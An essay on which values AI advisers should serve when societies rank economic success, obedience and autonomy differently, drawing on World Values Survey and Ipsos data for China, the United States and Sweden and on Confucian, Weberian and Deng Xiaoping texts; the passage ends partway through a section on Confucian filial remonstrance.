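# Whose Values Should an AI System Serve When Societies Rank Economic Success, Obedience and Autonomy Differently?

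## What is the dispute over whose values an AI system should serve?

Value alignment is the work of making an AI system act on chosen values or intentions, but this definition leaves open whose values those should be. People in very different societies now ask AI systems for advice about work, marriage and family. They disagree about how to rank earning and achieving, obeying parents or the state, and following one's own judgement as parts of a good life. The dispute is over which of these rankings, if any, an AI system should act on, and who may choose it.

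Suppose a student in Chengdu, China, is about to graduate. Her parents want her to sit the national civil-service examination, but a small animation studio has offered her a badly paid job that she loves. She asks an AI assistant which to choose.

The student is hypothetical, but her situation is common. Global Times reported in *China’s ‘strictest-ever’ 2027 civil service exam draws 3.45 million* (2026) that 3.45 million people qualified for the examination of 29 November 2026, which was to fill 35,700 posts, or about 97 candidates a post. The government reserved 24,600 of the posts for new graduates. The number of qualified candidates fell by 268,000 from the year before, the first fall after seven years of increases, but the government also cut the number of posts, so the odds barely changed. IANS's *Extraordinary rush to join China's bureaucracy demonstrates pressure* (2026), a news agency's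 summary of another outlet's report, lists the attractions as predictable pay, security, benefits and social status, in a year when 12.7 million students graduated and September unemployment among city-dwellers aged 16 to 24 who were not students was near 20%.

An assistant can give her the odds and the salaries, but these won't settle which she should choose. Recommending the examination because the post is secure and the pay will rise puts economic success first. Recommending it because her parents raised her and this is what they ask puts obedience first, and recommending the studio because the life is hers puts autonomy first. Even "Do what feels right to you" leaves the decision with her alone, as a defender of autonomy would advise. A list of pros and cons has to treat her parents' wish either as a reason that counts in itself or as a pressure for her to manage. She could sit the examination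 and keep the studio as a fallback, but if she passes, she will face the same question in the spring.

Researchers have written test questions very close to hers. One in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, concerns a painter whose parents want the security of a conventional job. The study pairs each choice with different reasons. Advice to keep painting can be based on the painter's right to shape their own life, or on the conformist idea that a person who already has a working role should honour it. So the reasons given for advice can rank values, just as its conclusion can.

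Scoring the advice also requires ranking values. *APRiL* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test) of Chinese social awareness, includes a reply in which a daughter tells her mother that she wants a career in a big city and will not marry a well-off man from home. The judge gave the reply 75, crediting the daughter for acknowledging her parents' sacrifices and explaining her own boundaries, but faulting her for dwelling on guilt, which might help her parents use those sacrifices to pressure her. A judge who cared more about obedience would have scored the same reply differently.

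### How values get into a system

Nobody types a ranking of success, obedience and autonomy into a chatbot. It builds up over several stages, and different people control them.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and it absorbs much of what that text treats as normal. English dominates the text, as Schmer-Galunder (2026) points out in *Culture in the Code*, an anthropologist's review of the assumptions behind AI. This may strongly affect the personal advice that models give. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten dilemmas to three leading models. In one, a student is failing a degree that their parents chose and borrowed to pay for, and wants to leave it to pursue a passion. Across all ten dilemmas, the advice averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for promoting personal autonomy, though the figure is rough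 because another language model did the scoring. Jeripity Venkata suggests that English advice writing is partly responsible, since self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts lean heavily towards the individual, but did not test this.

Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example answers to imitate. In preference training, people or other models mark which of two answers is better, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. The raters' own values can influence the model at this stage. Jeripity Venkata also suspects that most raters come from English-speaking, individualist societies and find answers that affirm autonomy more helpful.

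Researchers have not settled how much each of these stages matters. *Value Drifts* (2025), which followed versions of the open models Llama-3 and Qwen-3 through training, found that fine-tuning on example answers generally sets a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them afterwards. *Where do LLM values come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reached a different result with Olmo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish all its training data. The researchers ranked the model's values after every stage using 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two values from a list of 265. The ranking changed a great deal during fine-tuning and again during preference training. It changed least in the last stage, which rewarded the model only for answers that a program could check. Preference training raised a group of values that included goal orientation and luxury,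 but this is weak evidence that Olmo came to favour wealth, because the whole group tracked the model's readiness to comply with requests it might have refused. Both studies used fairly small open models, and large commercial ones may behave differently.

Many AI developers also write down how the model should behave in a model specification, which some call a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how one works. A few hard rules, such as the one against helping with bomb-making, bind everyone. Defaults apply until somebody changes them. When instructions conflict, the model should follow OpenAI over the developers who build products on its models, and those developers over users.

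No hard rule covers the graduate's question, so defaults would govern the answer, and those defaults are not neutral. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) includes the aim of maximising users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool, as far as is safe and feasible. Control over a tool is narrower than control over one's life, but a developer who trains a model to serve the person typing has partly decided that the graduate's wishes count for more than her parents'.

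Governments also set requirements. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold the core socialist values, twelve values that the state promotes. But training can give a model values that conflict with such rules. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) raises the possibility that Chinese models have inherited American values from English text and American training methods.

The business that deploys the model and the person using it make the final decisions, within the limits everyone else has set. A company that sells examination courses could instruct its assistant to encourage applicants. The graduate could write that she has already accepted the studio's offer and only wants help telling her mother.

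In January 2024, Axios observed in *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* that often only a system's makers know which values they are trying to build in. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, complained to Axios that the public cannot see how companies choose these values or whom they consult.

### Three ideals and three questions

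People who value economic success see earning, achieving and prospering as a large part of a good life or a good society. Obedience is doing what a parent, a superior or the state asks because they ask it. Autonomy is directing one's life by one's own judgement.

These values are easy to confuse in the graduate's case. Suppose her parents argue that the studio may fold within a year, and she sits the examination because the argument convinces her. She is then taking good advice rather than obeying them. She obeys if she would have sat it without the argument, just because they asked. Autonomy does not require her to take the job she loves, since she might decide for herself that a secure post suits her better. Obedience can also conflict with economic success, because parents sometimes ask for things that make a child poorer, such as staying close to home.

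The definitions also assume a view of what a person is. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI systems that help people flourish, warns that autonomy, duty and family obligation mean very different things in different societies. Schmer-Galunder gives the example of Ubuntu, an African philosophy that treats rights and responsibilities as belonging to people bound together in a community. On a view like that, it is hard to separate the graduate's judgement from her family's.

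A survey can measure how many parents in Sichuan want obedient children, but it cannot show whether they are right to want this. AI researchers have treated this gap between what people value and what they ought to value in opposite ways. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for value alignment, reproduces the answers people gave to international surveys. If a respondent thought that bribery was justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains text defending that position, and its makers leave the hard choices to others.

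*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues against aligning systems with whatever populations value. It cites UNICEF estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent "discipline" in a given month. A system that copied the world's preferences would support such norms where they are dominant unless its designers overruled them. The paper argues for overruling them openly, with stated minimum standards for factual accuracy, competence, honesty and the rule of law.

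The dispute is also about who may decide. Legitimacy, the right to decide for others, is different from being widely accepted or deciding well. A company might choose a ranking that most parents in Chengdu would welcome, or even the correct ranking if there is one, and still have had no right to choose it for them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* applies this distinction to research that tries to bring many people's values into AI. Such projects must decide what counts as a value, whose values to collect, how to measure them and what to do when they conflict. Each decision depends on some idea of what would make it legitimate, which Kasirzadeh thinks the researchers mostly leave unstated.

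### The argument in four premises

In his September 2022 essay *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that if people are not aligned with each other, it will be very hard to align an AI system with "humans in general". He wrote that researchers tend to picture either one user whose preferences the machine should learn, or the whole of humanity, which it should avoid destroying. Most situations fall between these two. One of his examples is a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, who want different things and cannot all have them.

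Some readers thought Miller was worrying too early. One compared the question to arguing over a rocket's destination before anyone knows whether it will explode on the launch pad. Another pointed out that an AI system could do plenty that would please almost everyone, such as curing cancer. Miller replied that focusing on the easy cases would mean not examining the dangerous conflicts between families, companies, nations and religions. One commenter said it would be a failure if an AI system enforced anything specifically "western". Another feared that a company would find a system's conclusions too western and override them with its own guess at what everybody else wants.

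By 2024 Axios had put the question to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that the company would stay out of a country only in extreme cases and was open to adjusting its answers for different countries or users. Researchers still ask the question in nearly the same terms as Miller. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of the values that models reflect, asks "Whose values should prevail?"

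When people put the dispute as a contest between the West and China, the argument usually runs like this:

1. The West holds secular ideals centred on autonomy.
2. China and other capitalist societies prize economic success.
3. An AI system must favour one ranking of values over the others.
4. Nobody has an evident right to choose that ranking.

The conclusion is that any AI system used across these societies imposes one morality, without authority, on people who hold another. This version of the argument leaves out obedience, although it is a large part of what the graduate's parents want from her.

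Surveys can test the claims about the West and China. Whether an AI system must favour one ranking is partly an engineering question, since a developer might build a system that adapts to each user. But *Positive Alignment* holds that where values are fundamentally opposed, designing an AI system requires a moral choice. OpenAI takes a similar view of its own models, because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. The claim about the right to choose is one of political philosophy. Schmer-Galunder asks whether machine-learning researchers should have the authority to define human values for the many societies their models affect, and doubts that technical skill equips them to interpret what those societies care about.

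## Do societies differ in how they rank success, obedience and autonomy?

Societies rank these values differently, but China and the West do not differ in the way the argument assumes. The Chinese public is more secular than the American public, and Chinese adults are more likely than Americans to want independent children and less likely to want obedient ones. The evidence supports the argument more on economic success, though how much more depends on which question people answered.

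### The World Values Survey

Most of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has asked people about their political, economic, religious and family values since 1981. Researchers repeat it every few years in rounds called waves. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) reports that it has covered 120 countries over seven waves, and about half of its questions overlap with those of a sister project, the European Values Study. The two projects pooled their answers for the seventh wave, and the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* reports more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions.

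The interviews in China for that wave took place in 2018. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, so newer answers may soon replace the Chinese figures.

Ronald Inglehart, the American political scientist who was the survey's founding president, used factor analysis to reduce its long questionnaire to a map with two axes. Factor analysis looks for questions whose answers tend to go together. He later revised the map with Christian Welzel. Zhong and Inglehart (2024), in *China as Number One?*, a collection of studies of Chinese values, report that two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between the 43 countries in the 1990 data. Researchers found the same two dimensions when they repeated the analysis on later waves.

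The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People in traditional societies emphasise religion, favour large families and want more respect for authority, while people in secular-rational societies care less about all of these. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those at the self-expression end care more about taking part in decisions, equality between men and women, and tolerance of people unlike themselves.

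China is high on the secular-rational axis but towards the survival end of the axis that runs from survival to self-expression. Protestant Europe, which includes Sweden, is also very secular-rational but leans strongly towards self-expression. The United States also leans towards self-expression but is much more traditional than most other rich countries. Researchers have disputed whether the data justify two axes, since a single scale of modernisation fits many countries quite well. It fits China badly, because China looks modern on the secular-rational axis and much less so on the self-expression axis.

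Two of the survey's results, which Zhong and Inglehart give by cultural region, show how this works.

| Region | God is very important in my life (%) | Holds materialist values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 50 |
| Confucian-influenced countries | 8 | 44 |
| Protestant Europe | 11 | 15 |
| Catholic Europe | 21 | 24 |
| English-speaking countries | 25 | 20 |
| Orthodox countries | 43 | 42 |
| South Asia | 53 | 41 |
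| Latin America | 58 | 25 |
| African and Islamic countries | 74 | 38 |

China is at the secular extreme on religion. English-speaking respondents are about eight times as likely as Chinese respondents to call God very important. So if secularity distinguished the West from other societies, China would count as more Western than the United States. The argument's first premise also links secularity to autonomy, but a person can have no religion and still think that children should do as their parents ask.

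The materialist column looks more like the familiar contrast, but the word is misleading because survey researchers use it for people who give priority to economic and physical security. Respondents choose their country's most important aims from short lists. The materialist choices include keeping order, fighting rising prices, having strong defence forces and fighting crime. Postmaterialist choices include protecting free speech, giving people more say at work and in government, and moving towards a society where ideas count more than money. A retired couple who worry about food prices and burglary would count as materialists even if they had no wish to be rich. The result fits the graduate's parents, who want her to have a secure post, better than it fits people who think prospering is a large part of a good life.

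China looks much less like a secular-rational society in its attitudes to authority. In every Chinese wave, interviewers have asked whether greater respect for authority would be good, bad or neither. John James Kennedy, in his chapter of Zhong and Inglehart's book, reports that 24% said it would be good in 1990, 41% in 1995, 53% in 2001, 43% in 2007, 41% in 2013 and 61% in 2018. The seventh-wave figures for China's neighbours were far lower, at 23% in Hong Kong, 19% in Taiwan, 18% in South Korea and 2% in Japan.

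Kennedy attributes the latest rise to the nationalist and conservative campaigns of Xi Jinping's government, not to Confucian tradition. China's neighbours share that tradition but answer differently, which supports him in ruling it out. His evidence for the campaigns is largely their timing. Some of the earlier figures are also uncertain. The 1990 survey took place a year after the Tiananmen Square crackdown and drew about 70% of its sample from cities, when over 70% of the population was rural. In 2007, 29% of respondents said they did not know, and some people may conceal their political views from interviewers. The question is also imprecise, because someone who wants more respect for teachers and judges may not think people should do whatever the state asks.

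### What adults want children to learn

The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values*, which sets out the questions behind the map, puts respect for authority on the same axis as a question about raising children, which Chinese respondents answer very differently. Interviewers show people a list of qualities that children can learn at home and ask them to choose up to five that are especially important. King's College London compared the answers in 24 countries. The table gives the percentages for three of them, from surveys in 2017 and 2018.

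| Quality | China | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 79 | 56 | 66 |
| Hard work | 71 | 68 | 8 |
| Thrift | 40 | 27 | 31 |
| Determination | 21 | 39 | 41 |
| Obedience | 6 | 21 | 7 |
| Religious faith | 1 | 32 | 5 |

Of the 24 countries, only Norway had a higher figure for independence than China, at 85%, and only Japan and South Korea had lower figures for obedience. Kennedy reports a similar pattern in China in 1990, with 84% choosing independence and 8% choosing obedience. That year 39% of Americans chose obedience, so the gap between the two countries on obedience was even larger then.

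Researchers combine four of the qualities into an autonomy index. The Quality of Government Institute's *Autonomy Index* lists them as independence, determination, obedience and religious faith, and the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* gives the formula. Each quality counts as 1 if the respondent chose it and 2 if not:

autonomy index = (religious faith + obedience) − (independence + determination)

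Suppose the graduate's mother chose independence, hard work, thrift, responsibility and good manners. Independence counts as 1 and the other three qualities in the formula count as 2 each, so her score is (2 + 2) − (1 + 2) = 1. Hard work and thrift don't affect her score, but choosing obedience instead of thrift would have made it 0. The scale runs from −2 to +2, and in the sixth-wave data that IHSN's *Autonomy Index (Y003)* describes, 62.5% of about 89,500 respondents scored 0 or less. By this measure she favours autonomy more than most people in the survey, but she could still ask her daughter to sit the civil-service examination.

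The national averages from the table are about 0.93 for China, 0.95 for Sweden and 0.42 for the United States. More than half of the gap between the United States and the other two countries comes from the item on religious faith. Without it, the averages would be 0.94 for China, 1.00 for Sweden and 0.74 for the United States. It is doubtful whether faith belongs in a measure of autonomy, since a parent can hope that a child will believe in God and also want the child to make her own decisions.

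The Quality of Government Institute's *Emancipative Values* describes a different measure, by Welzel, that drops faith and determination, keeps independence and the absence of obedience, and adds imagination. In China, 22% of respondents chose imagination, compared with 30% in the United States and 44% in Sweden. On a scale from 0 to 1, the percentages for these three items give China about 0.65, the United States 0.55 and Sweden 0.68. The order of the countries stays the same, though the gaps are small.

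The harder problem is that "independence" can mean either the ability to decide for oneself, which is autonomy, or the ability to look after oneself, by earning a living and running a household without help. A mother who wants her daughter to have a safe government salary might choose independence in the second sense. The question does not separate the two meanings, and the share of people who have each in mind may differ between countries.

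Other survey answers give some reason to suspect that the practical meaning is common in China. King's College London reports that 98% of Chinese respondents agreed that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, compared with 40% of Americans and 30% of Swedes. In China, 74% agreed that having children is a duty towards society, compared with 10% in the United States and 8% in Sweden. People with these views may want a child who can cope alone but also expect her to consider her family when she decides how to live. This evidence is indirect, because someone can decide for herself that she has a duty to care for her elderly parents, and caring for them is different from obeying them.

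The low figures for obedience may also be misleading, because respondents could choose only five qualities and may have left out one that they took for granted or thought other choices covered. In China, 84% chose good manners, compared with 52% in the United States, and some of those Chinese respondents may think that a well-mannered child does what her parents ask. The question is also about children at home, so the answers don't show how far people think a 22-year-old graduate should give way to her parents over a job. Parental approval may matter as much to Americans as to Chinese people, since 81% of Americans said that making their parents proud had been one of their main goals in life, compared with 76% in China.

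### The evidence for the stereotype

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on Materialism, Finances and Family* (2013), an online poll of about 16,000 people in 20 countries, came closer than these questions to measuring whether people think a good life is a prosperous one. In China, 71% agreed with the statement "I measure my success by the things I own", more than in any other country polled, compared with 21% in the United States and 7% in Sweden. China also had the highest share who felt under a lot of pressure to be successful and make money, at 68%, compared with 46% in the United States and 26% in Sweden.

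The gap on possessions is too wide to dismiss, but it exaggerates how strongly people felt. In Ipsos's detailed tables (2013), only 14% of Chinese respondents strongly agreed with the statement, while 57% "tended to agree". In India and Turkey, 23% strongly agreed. The Chinese sample was also not typical of the country. Only 41% of people in China used the internet then, and Ipsos warned that its respondents did not reflect the general population because they had to meet minimum levels of education or income.

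People may also differ in what they are willing to admit. In Ipsos' *Britons less likely to say they're materialistic than most other countries*, Bobby Duffy, who ran the firm's social research, suggested that the British reject the statement "perhaps because we have more possessions to begin with". A family that bought its first car last year can see it as proof of success, while a family that has always had one may hardly notice it. Feeling pressure to make money is also different from holding it as an ideal, since a student may feel that pressure constantly and think it the worst thing about her society.

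These answers vary among East Asian countries and among capitalist ones, so they don't reflect something that either group has in common. Only 22% of Japanese respondents measured success by possessions, almost the same as in the United States, compared with 45% in South Korea and 34% in France, where the figure was slightly higher than in Russia. Just 29% of Japanese respondents felt under pressure to make money.

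The psychologist Shalom Schwartz offers better support for the stereotype, because his theory has categories close to both success and obedience. He and his colleagues asked schoolteachers and students in dozens of countries to rate the importance of various values as guiding principles in their lives, then compared national averages. Schwartz holds that every society must settle three problems. The first is how much people belong to their group (embeddedness) or follow their own ideas and feelings (autonomy). The second is whether unequal power and fixed roles are right (hierarchy) or people should treat one another as equals (egalitarianism). The third is whether to change the world through ambition and self-assertion (mastery) or fit into it as it is (harmony).

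On Schwartz's maps, China scores high on both mastery and hierarchy, which roughly fits the idea of an ambitious and obedient society. Western Europe leans towards egalitarianism and intellectual autonomy. But mastery and hierarchy are broader than economic success and obedience. Mastery covers the ambitions of a scientist or a campaigner as well as those of someone who wants to earn more, and people can accept a hierarchy because they think it works well, without believing that they should do something merely because a superior asks. The surveys also relied on teachers and students, so the results are a poor guide to how farmers or factory workers think.

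### "Capitalist" or "Western"?

The argument's second premise groups China with "other capitalist societies". Sweden has private companies, a stock market and some very rich families, so "capitalist" in the ordinary sense would cover Sweden as well as China and the United States. The label separates Sweden from the other two only if it means a more competitive kind of capitalism.

In 2007, Schwartz compared the values of rich capitalist countries with the way they run their economies. Countries that relied more on market competition, with the United States as the main example, tended to put more weight on mastery and hierarchy, while those where firms, unions and governments coordinated more tended towards egalitarianism and harmony. This supports the idea that different kinds of capitalism go with different values, though it cannot show which caused which. China was not part of the comparison,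 so the findings are better evidence about divisions within the rich world than about China.

Only the survey answers on hard work strongly support grouping the United States and China together as competitive capitalist societies. Hard work was among the choices of 71% of respondents in China and 68% in the United States, but only 8% in Sweden. The other questions did not follow this pattern, so the case for treating the two countries as versions of one moral outlook is not strong. Valuing hard work can hardly be a mark of American-style capitalism either, since Poland, Russia, Greece and Nigeria all had higher figures than both countries.

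The United States is closer to Sweden than to China on most of the other questions: measuring success by possessions, the duty to care for parents, the duty to have children, thrift and independence. It is roughly halfway between the two on pressure to make money and about equally far from both on obedience. On religious faith, it differs more from each of them than they do from each other.

"Western" is therefore the better of the two labels for predicting what Americans will say, but it is not a good one. Across Western countries, the share of people who want children to learn hard work varies from about a tenth to two-thirds. Views on family duty don't divide neatly between East and West either. King's College London found that 75% of Italians and 73% of the French thought adult children had a duty to care for their parents, compared with 26% of people in Japan.

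### Scarcity and generations

Inglehart proposed that poorer societies put security first because people give priority to whatever is in short supply, an idea he called the scarcity hypothesis. On this view, people who may not be able to pay for food or medicine care most about income and order, while those who have never had this worry turn to self-expression and autonomy. Security here depends not only on money but also on peace, welfare provision, protection from crime and disease, and whether people feel safe.

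His second hypothesis, about socialisation, is that people form their basic priorities before adulthood and largely keep them. A woman who grew up hungry would still put security first when she is comfortably off at 60. A society's values would then change mainly as younger people replace older ones, decades after its economy has grown.

Yu Yan tested this in China, where average national income per person rose from about $2,500 in 1995 to $16,100 in 2018. Yan's study, another chapter of Zhong and Inglehart's book, used 9,827 interviews from the five Chinese survey waves over those years. Respondents chose the two most important aims from each of three lists of four, and Yan counted how many of the five postmaterialist aims each respondent chose. The average was 1.31 in China, compared with 2.19 in the United States, 2.71 in Sweden and 2.75 in Germany.

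As Inglehart would have expected, younger people in China were more postmaterialist. The average score was 1.17 for those born before 1950, 1.20 for those born from 1950 to 1964, 1.35 for those born from 1965 to 1981, and 1.53 for the youngest generation. In Yan's statistical model, people's generation also mattered more than the year in which they answered.

Other results fit less well. Yan predicted an especially large gap between generations in China because its economy had grown so fast. But the largest gap between any two age groups there was 0.37, smaller than in the United States (0.42) or Germany (0.64), and far smaller than in South Korea (1.04). Yan argues that China became secure too recently for the change to have fully appeared, whereas South Korea and Germany grew fastest decades ago. This is plausible, but Yan proposed it after seeing the results. Wealth also doesn't fully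 explain the scores of richer societies. Singapore had the highest income of the nine societies Yan compared, but its score of 2.05 was lower than those of the United States and Japan.

The trend has also stalled. The Chinese average peaked at 1.39 in 2013 and fell to 1.32 in 2018, and the youngest generation moved back towards materialism more than the others. Yan suggests rising nationalism, economic inequality and government influence over social media as possible causes, but does not test them. The shift would be consistent with the scarcity hypothesis if young people feel less secure than their country's growth rate would suggest. Such insecurity would also fit the large number of applicants for government jobs, though neither fact proves the other.

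People can also change their minds long after childhood. King's College London found that the share of British people who thought obedience especially important for children fell from 50% in 1998 to 11% in 2022. Among those born before 1945, it fell from 56% in 1999 to 24% in 2020. Younger generations replacing older ones cannot explain a change that large within one generation. Yan's measure does not include obedience, but the British result is a reason not to treat any of these rankings as permanent.

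If scarcity explains much of the difference in materialism, some apparent moral disagreement comes from circumstances. A Chinese father and a Swedish father might agree that living one's own life matters a great deal, but disagree about whether a career at a small animation studio is too risky for a daughter. Better unemployment insurance could then bring their advice closer together than any ethical argument would. Scarcity would not explain all the disagreement, though, since the duty to care for parents is almost as widely accepted in Egypt and Nigeria as in China, while acceptance in rich countries ranges from 26% in Japan to 75% in Italy.

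National averages also hide much disagreement within countries. In Yan's data, 13% of Chinese respondents chose at least three postmaterialist aims, and more than 60% of Americans chose fewer than three. After Yan adjusted for age, class and sex, Chinese people with higher education scored 0.46 points above those with no schooling, a larger gap than the one between the oldest and youngest generations. In 2018, better-educated Chinese respondents were more likely to say that greater respect for authority would be bad, while those with higher incomes were more likely to welcome it.

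An assistant that guessed the graduate's values from her nationality would therefore often be wrong. Her age and degree both make postmaterialist answers more likely than the Chinese average suggests, but she also belongs to the generation whose values shifted back most sharply towards security. If she says she wants to be independent, she may mean choosing her own work, or earning enough to stop taking money from her parents.

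## How do their defenders justify success, obedience and autonomy?

Surveys count the people who hold a value but do not record their reasons. Those reasons matter because any advice to the graduate will rest on some of them, and because people who rank these ideals differently may still find each other's arguments sensible. The best defences are more limited than the slogans. Writers who praised wealth mostly cared about how people earned it or what it was for. Confucian writers told children to refuse some orders, and philosophers who defended autonomy rarely took it to mean doing whatever one likes.

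### Economic success

The simplest argument for prosperity is that poverty is miserable and money ends it. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms from the late 1970s, told a Japanese delegation that "Socialism means eliminating poverty" (*Building a Socialism With a Specifically Chinese Character*, 1984). He aimed to raise national income to $800 a head by the end of the century, a target he called low for Japan but ambitious for China. For people that poor, more income means food, medicine and a dry house. People need these things whatever else they want, so the argument doesn't depend on a theory of the good life.

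In the *Interview with Mike Wallace of 60 Minutes* (1986), Deng said that "to get rich is no sin" and that getting rich in a socialist society meant prosperity for the entire people. Many people credit him with the stronger slogan "to get rich is glorious", but in the interview Wallace used that phrase, attributing it to Chinese leaders. Deng would let some people and regions prosper first because he thought everyone else would then prosper sooner. This argument defends private wealth as a means to common prosperity, so it fails wherever the rich get richer without helping anyone else. Deng also promised that China would not allow a new bourgeoisie, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of billionaires it has produced since.

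In an older argument, success is something a child owes her family. In Chinese Notes' *The Classic of Filial Piety*, a short Confucian text, Confucius tells his disciple Zeng that filial piety, a child's duty to her parents, begins with protecting the body they gave her and ends with making a name that brings them honour. Ordinary people fulfil the duty by behaving carefully and living thriftily so that they can support their parents. *The Government of the Sages*, the ninth chapter of the same work, says the debt is so large because a son gets his life from his parents, and "no greater gift could possibly be transmitted".

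On this view, the graduate's parents can hope for a government salary without being greedy. The salary would help support them in old age, and they could tell the neighbours about it. But the *Classic* says a good name must come from following the Way, the Confucian term for right conduct, so a daughter who got rich by fraud would not have repaid her parents.

The sociologist Max Weber (1905) argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* that strict Protestants, who treated earning as proof of good character, unintentionally helped to create modern capitalism. They worried about whether God had chosen to save them and looked for signs. The surest sign was steady, methodical work in a calling, the occupation God had prepared for them, and they saw wealth from such work as a mark of his blessing. The English minister Richard Baxter told his readers that if God showed them a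 lawful way to earn more, without wronging their own soul or anyone else, they should take it, but they were not to enjoy the money much. He considered wasted time the worst of sins and counted more than six to eight hours' sleep as waste. Because these Protestants earned a lot and spent little, they had money to invest.

Benjamin Franklin, the American printer and statesman, later dropped most of the theology and kept the habits. Weber found his attitude strange because Franklin seemed to treat earning ever more money as a duty, whether or not it made anyone happier. To show how unusual this was, Weber described a farm worker who mowed two and a half acres a day at one mark an acre. When his employer raised the rate to one and a quarter marks, the worker mowed only two acres, which still earned him his usual two and a half marks, because he preferred the free time to the extra pay.

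Weber wrote that China had long had capitalism, and mandarins as greedy as anyone, but lacked the belief that earning was a moral duty, which he thought belonged to western Europe and America. His explanation of Protestant wealth is open to dispute. In 2009 the economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer, but that better schooling could explain this, since Protestants wanted people to read the Bible. Even if schooling made Protestants richer, Weber may still have been right about how they justified their work.

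Suppose a woman of 35 sells high-interest loans by telephone. She is good at it, and has bought a flat and paid for her father's heart operation, but she despises the work. The argument from poverty gave her a good reason to take the job, but it gives her a much weaker reason to stay now that she and her father are safe. The argument from family debt doesn't clearly favour staying either, because she would be ashamed for her father to hear one of her calls.

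Baxter would have asked whether the loans wronged her customers. If they did, she should leave. If they were fair and merely dull to sell, he would probably have told her to stay, because he valued hard work whether or not the worker liked it. She could find meaning in that if she shared his faith. Most modern workers don't, and Weber thought they kept working with the same discipline because the economy left them no choice: "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." Her success shows that she is capable and has looked after her father, but she can't tell from it whether to spend another thirty years on the telephone, because that depends on what she wants her life to be.

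### Involution and lying flat

Some sharp critics of economic success are Chinese. In a 2018 Guardian article excerpted by Facts and Details, the novelist Yu Hua wrote that within thirty years China had gone from an era when politics came first to "an era when only money counts". He also criticized the earlier era, which he said had suppressed human nature.

Around 2020, Chinese students and office workers began to complain of *neijuan*, or involution, meaning competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had used the English word in the 1960s for rice farming in Java, where families put ever more labour into the same land without becoming better off. China's civil-service examination is a good example of such competition. If each of the 3.45 million candidates studied for an extra hundred hours, the government would still fill 35,700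 posts. The officials might be better informed, but the number of families with a secure income would not increase.

Xiang Biao, a Chinese anthropologist who helped popularise the term, added that people in this kind of competition find it very hard to leave because others treat leaving as a moral failure. In April 2021 Luo Huazhong, a former factory worker, defended leaving in an online essay titled "Lying flat is justice". He described living cheaply with little regular work and compared himself to Diogenes, the Greek philosopher who slept in a large jar. "Lying flat", or *tangping*, soon became a name for refusing overtime, promotion, marriage or a mortgage.

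A commentary in Nanfang Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, called lying flat shameful. That autumn, Xi Jinping wrote that China should avoid both involution and lying flat by giving more people the chance to get rich. His argument addresses people who would compete if they had better odds, but not those who don't want to get rich.

The best objection to lying flat is that somebody else has to do the work. A man who lives on very little still eats food that others grow, and if he is an only child, his parents may have nobody else to support them. His defenders can reply that he turns down only the work that would pay for things he doesn't need. Weber's mower made much the same choice, but Weber put it down to habit, whereas Luo had tried the other way of living and gave reasons for rejecting it.

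### Obedience

Confucius is known as the philosopher of obedience. The evidence is mostly in the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings and conversations. Eno (2015), in *Analects of Confucius*, warns that Confucius's followers compiled it over two or three centuries, and that modern scholars trust little of it as a record of his words. So "Confucius" here means a character in the Confucian classics, whose views vary from one text to another.

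In the *Analects*, Confucius says that filial piety "is being obedient." But when a disciple asks what he meant, he says that children should follow ritual in serving their parents while they live, and in burying them and sacrificing to them when they die. He also complains that people think feeding their parents is enough. Dogs and horses do something similar for their own kin, he says, so reverence is what distinguishes the human duty.

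Confucius expects a reverent child to argue. In a passage that 5000yan's *Filial Remonstrance and the Art of Gentle Persuasion* gives in Chinese and English, he tells children to protest gently against what their parents are doing. If the parents won't listen, the child should stay respectful, without opposing them or resenting it.

The *Classic of Filial Piety* is more forceful. In the chapter "Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance" (Chinese Text Project), Zeng asks whether a son is filial if he simply obeys his father's orders. Confucius replies, "What words are these!" He says that a ruler with seven ministers willing to stand up to him could keep his kingdom even if he governed badly, and that a father whose son stands up to him will not sink into wrongdoing. A son therefore has to object when his father is about to do wrong. The idea is that loyalty to someone includes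 caring what kind of person he becomes, so a son who agrees to everything fails his father.

Confucian texts differ on what a son should do if his father refuses to listen. Early ritual rules told a minister to leave his ruler's service after three failed protests, but told a son to weep and follow his father. In the book of Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, the chapter *Way of the Son* (Chinese Text Project) says the highest conduct is to follow the Way over one's ruler and what is right over one's father. A filial son disobeys if obeying would endanger his parents, disgrace them or require him to behave like an animal. Later, a duke asks Confucius three times whether obedience makes a son filial and a minister loyal, and gets no answer. Confucius then tells a disciple that it depends on whether they have examined why they are obeying.

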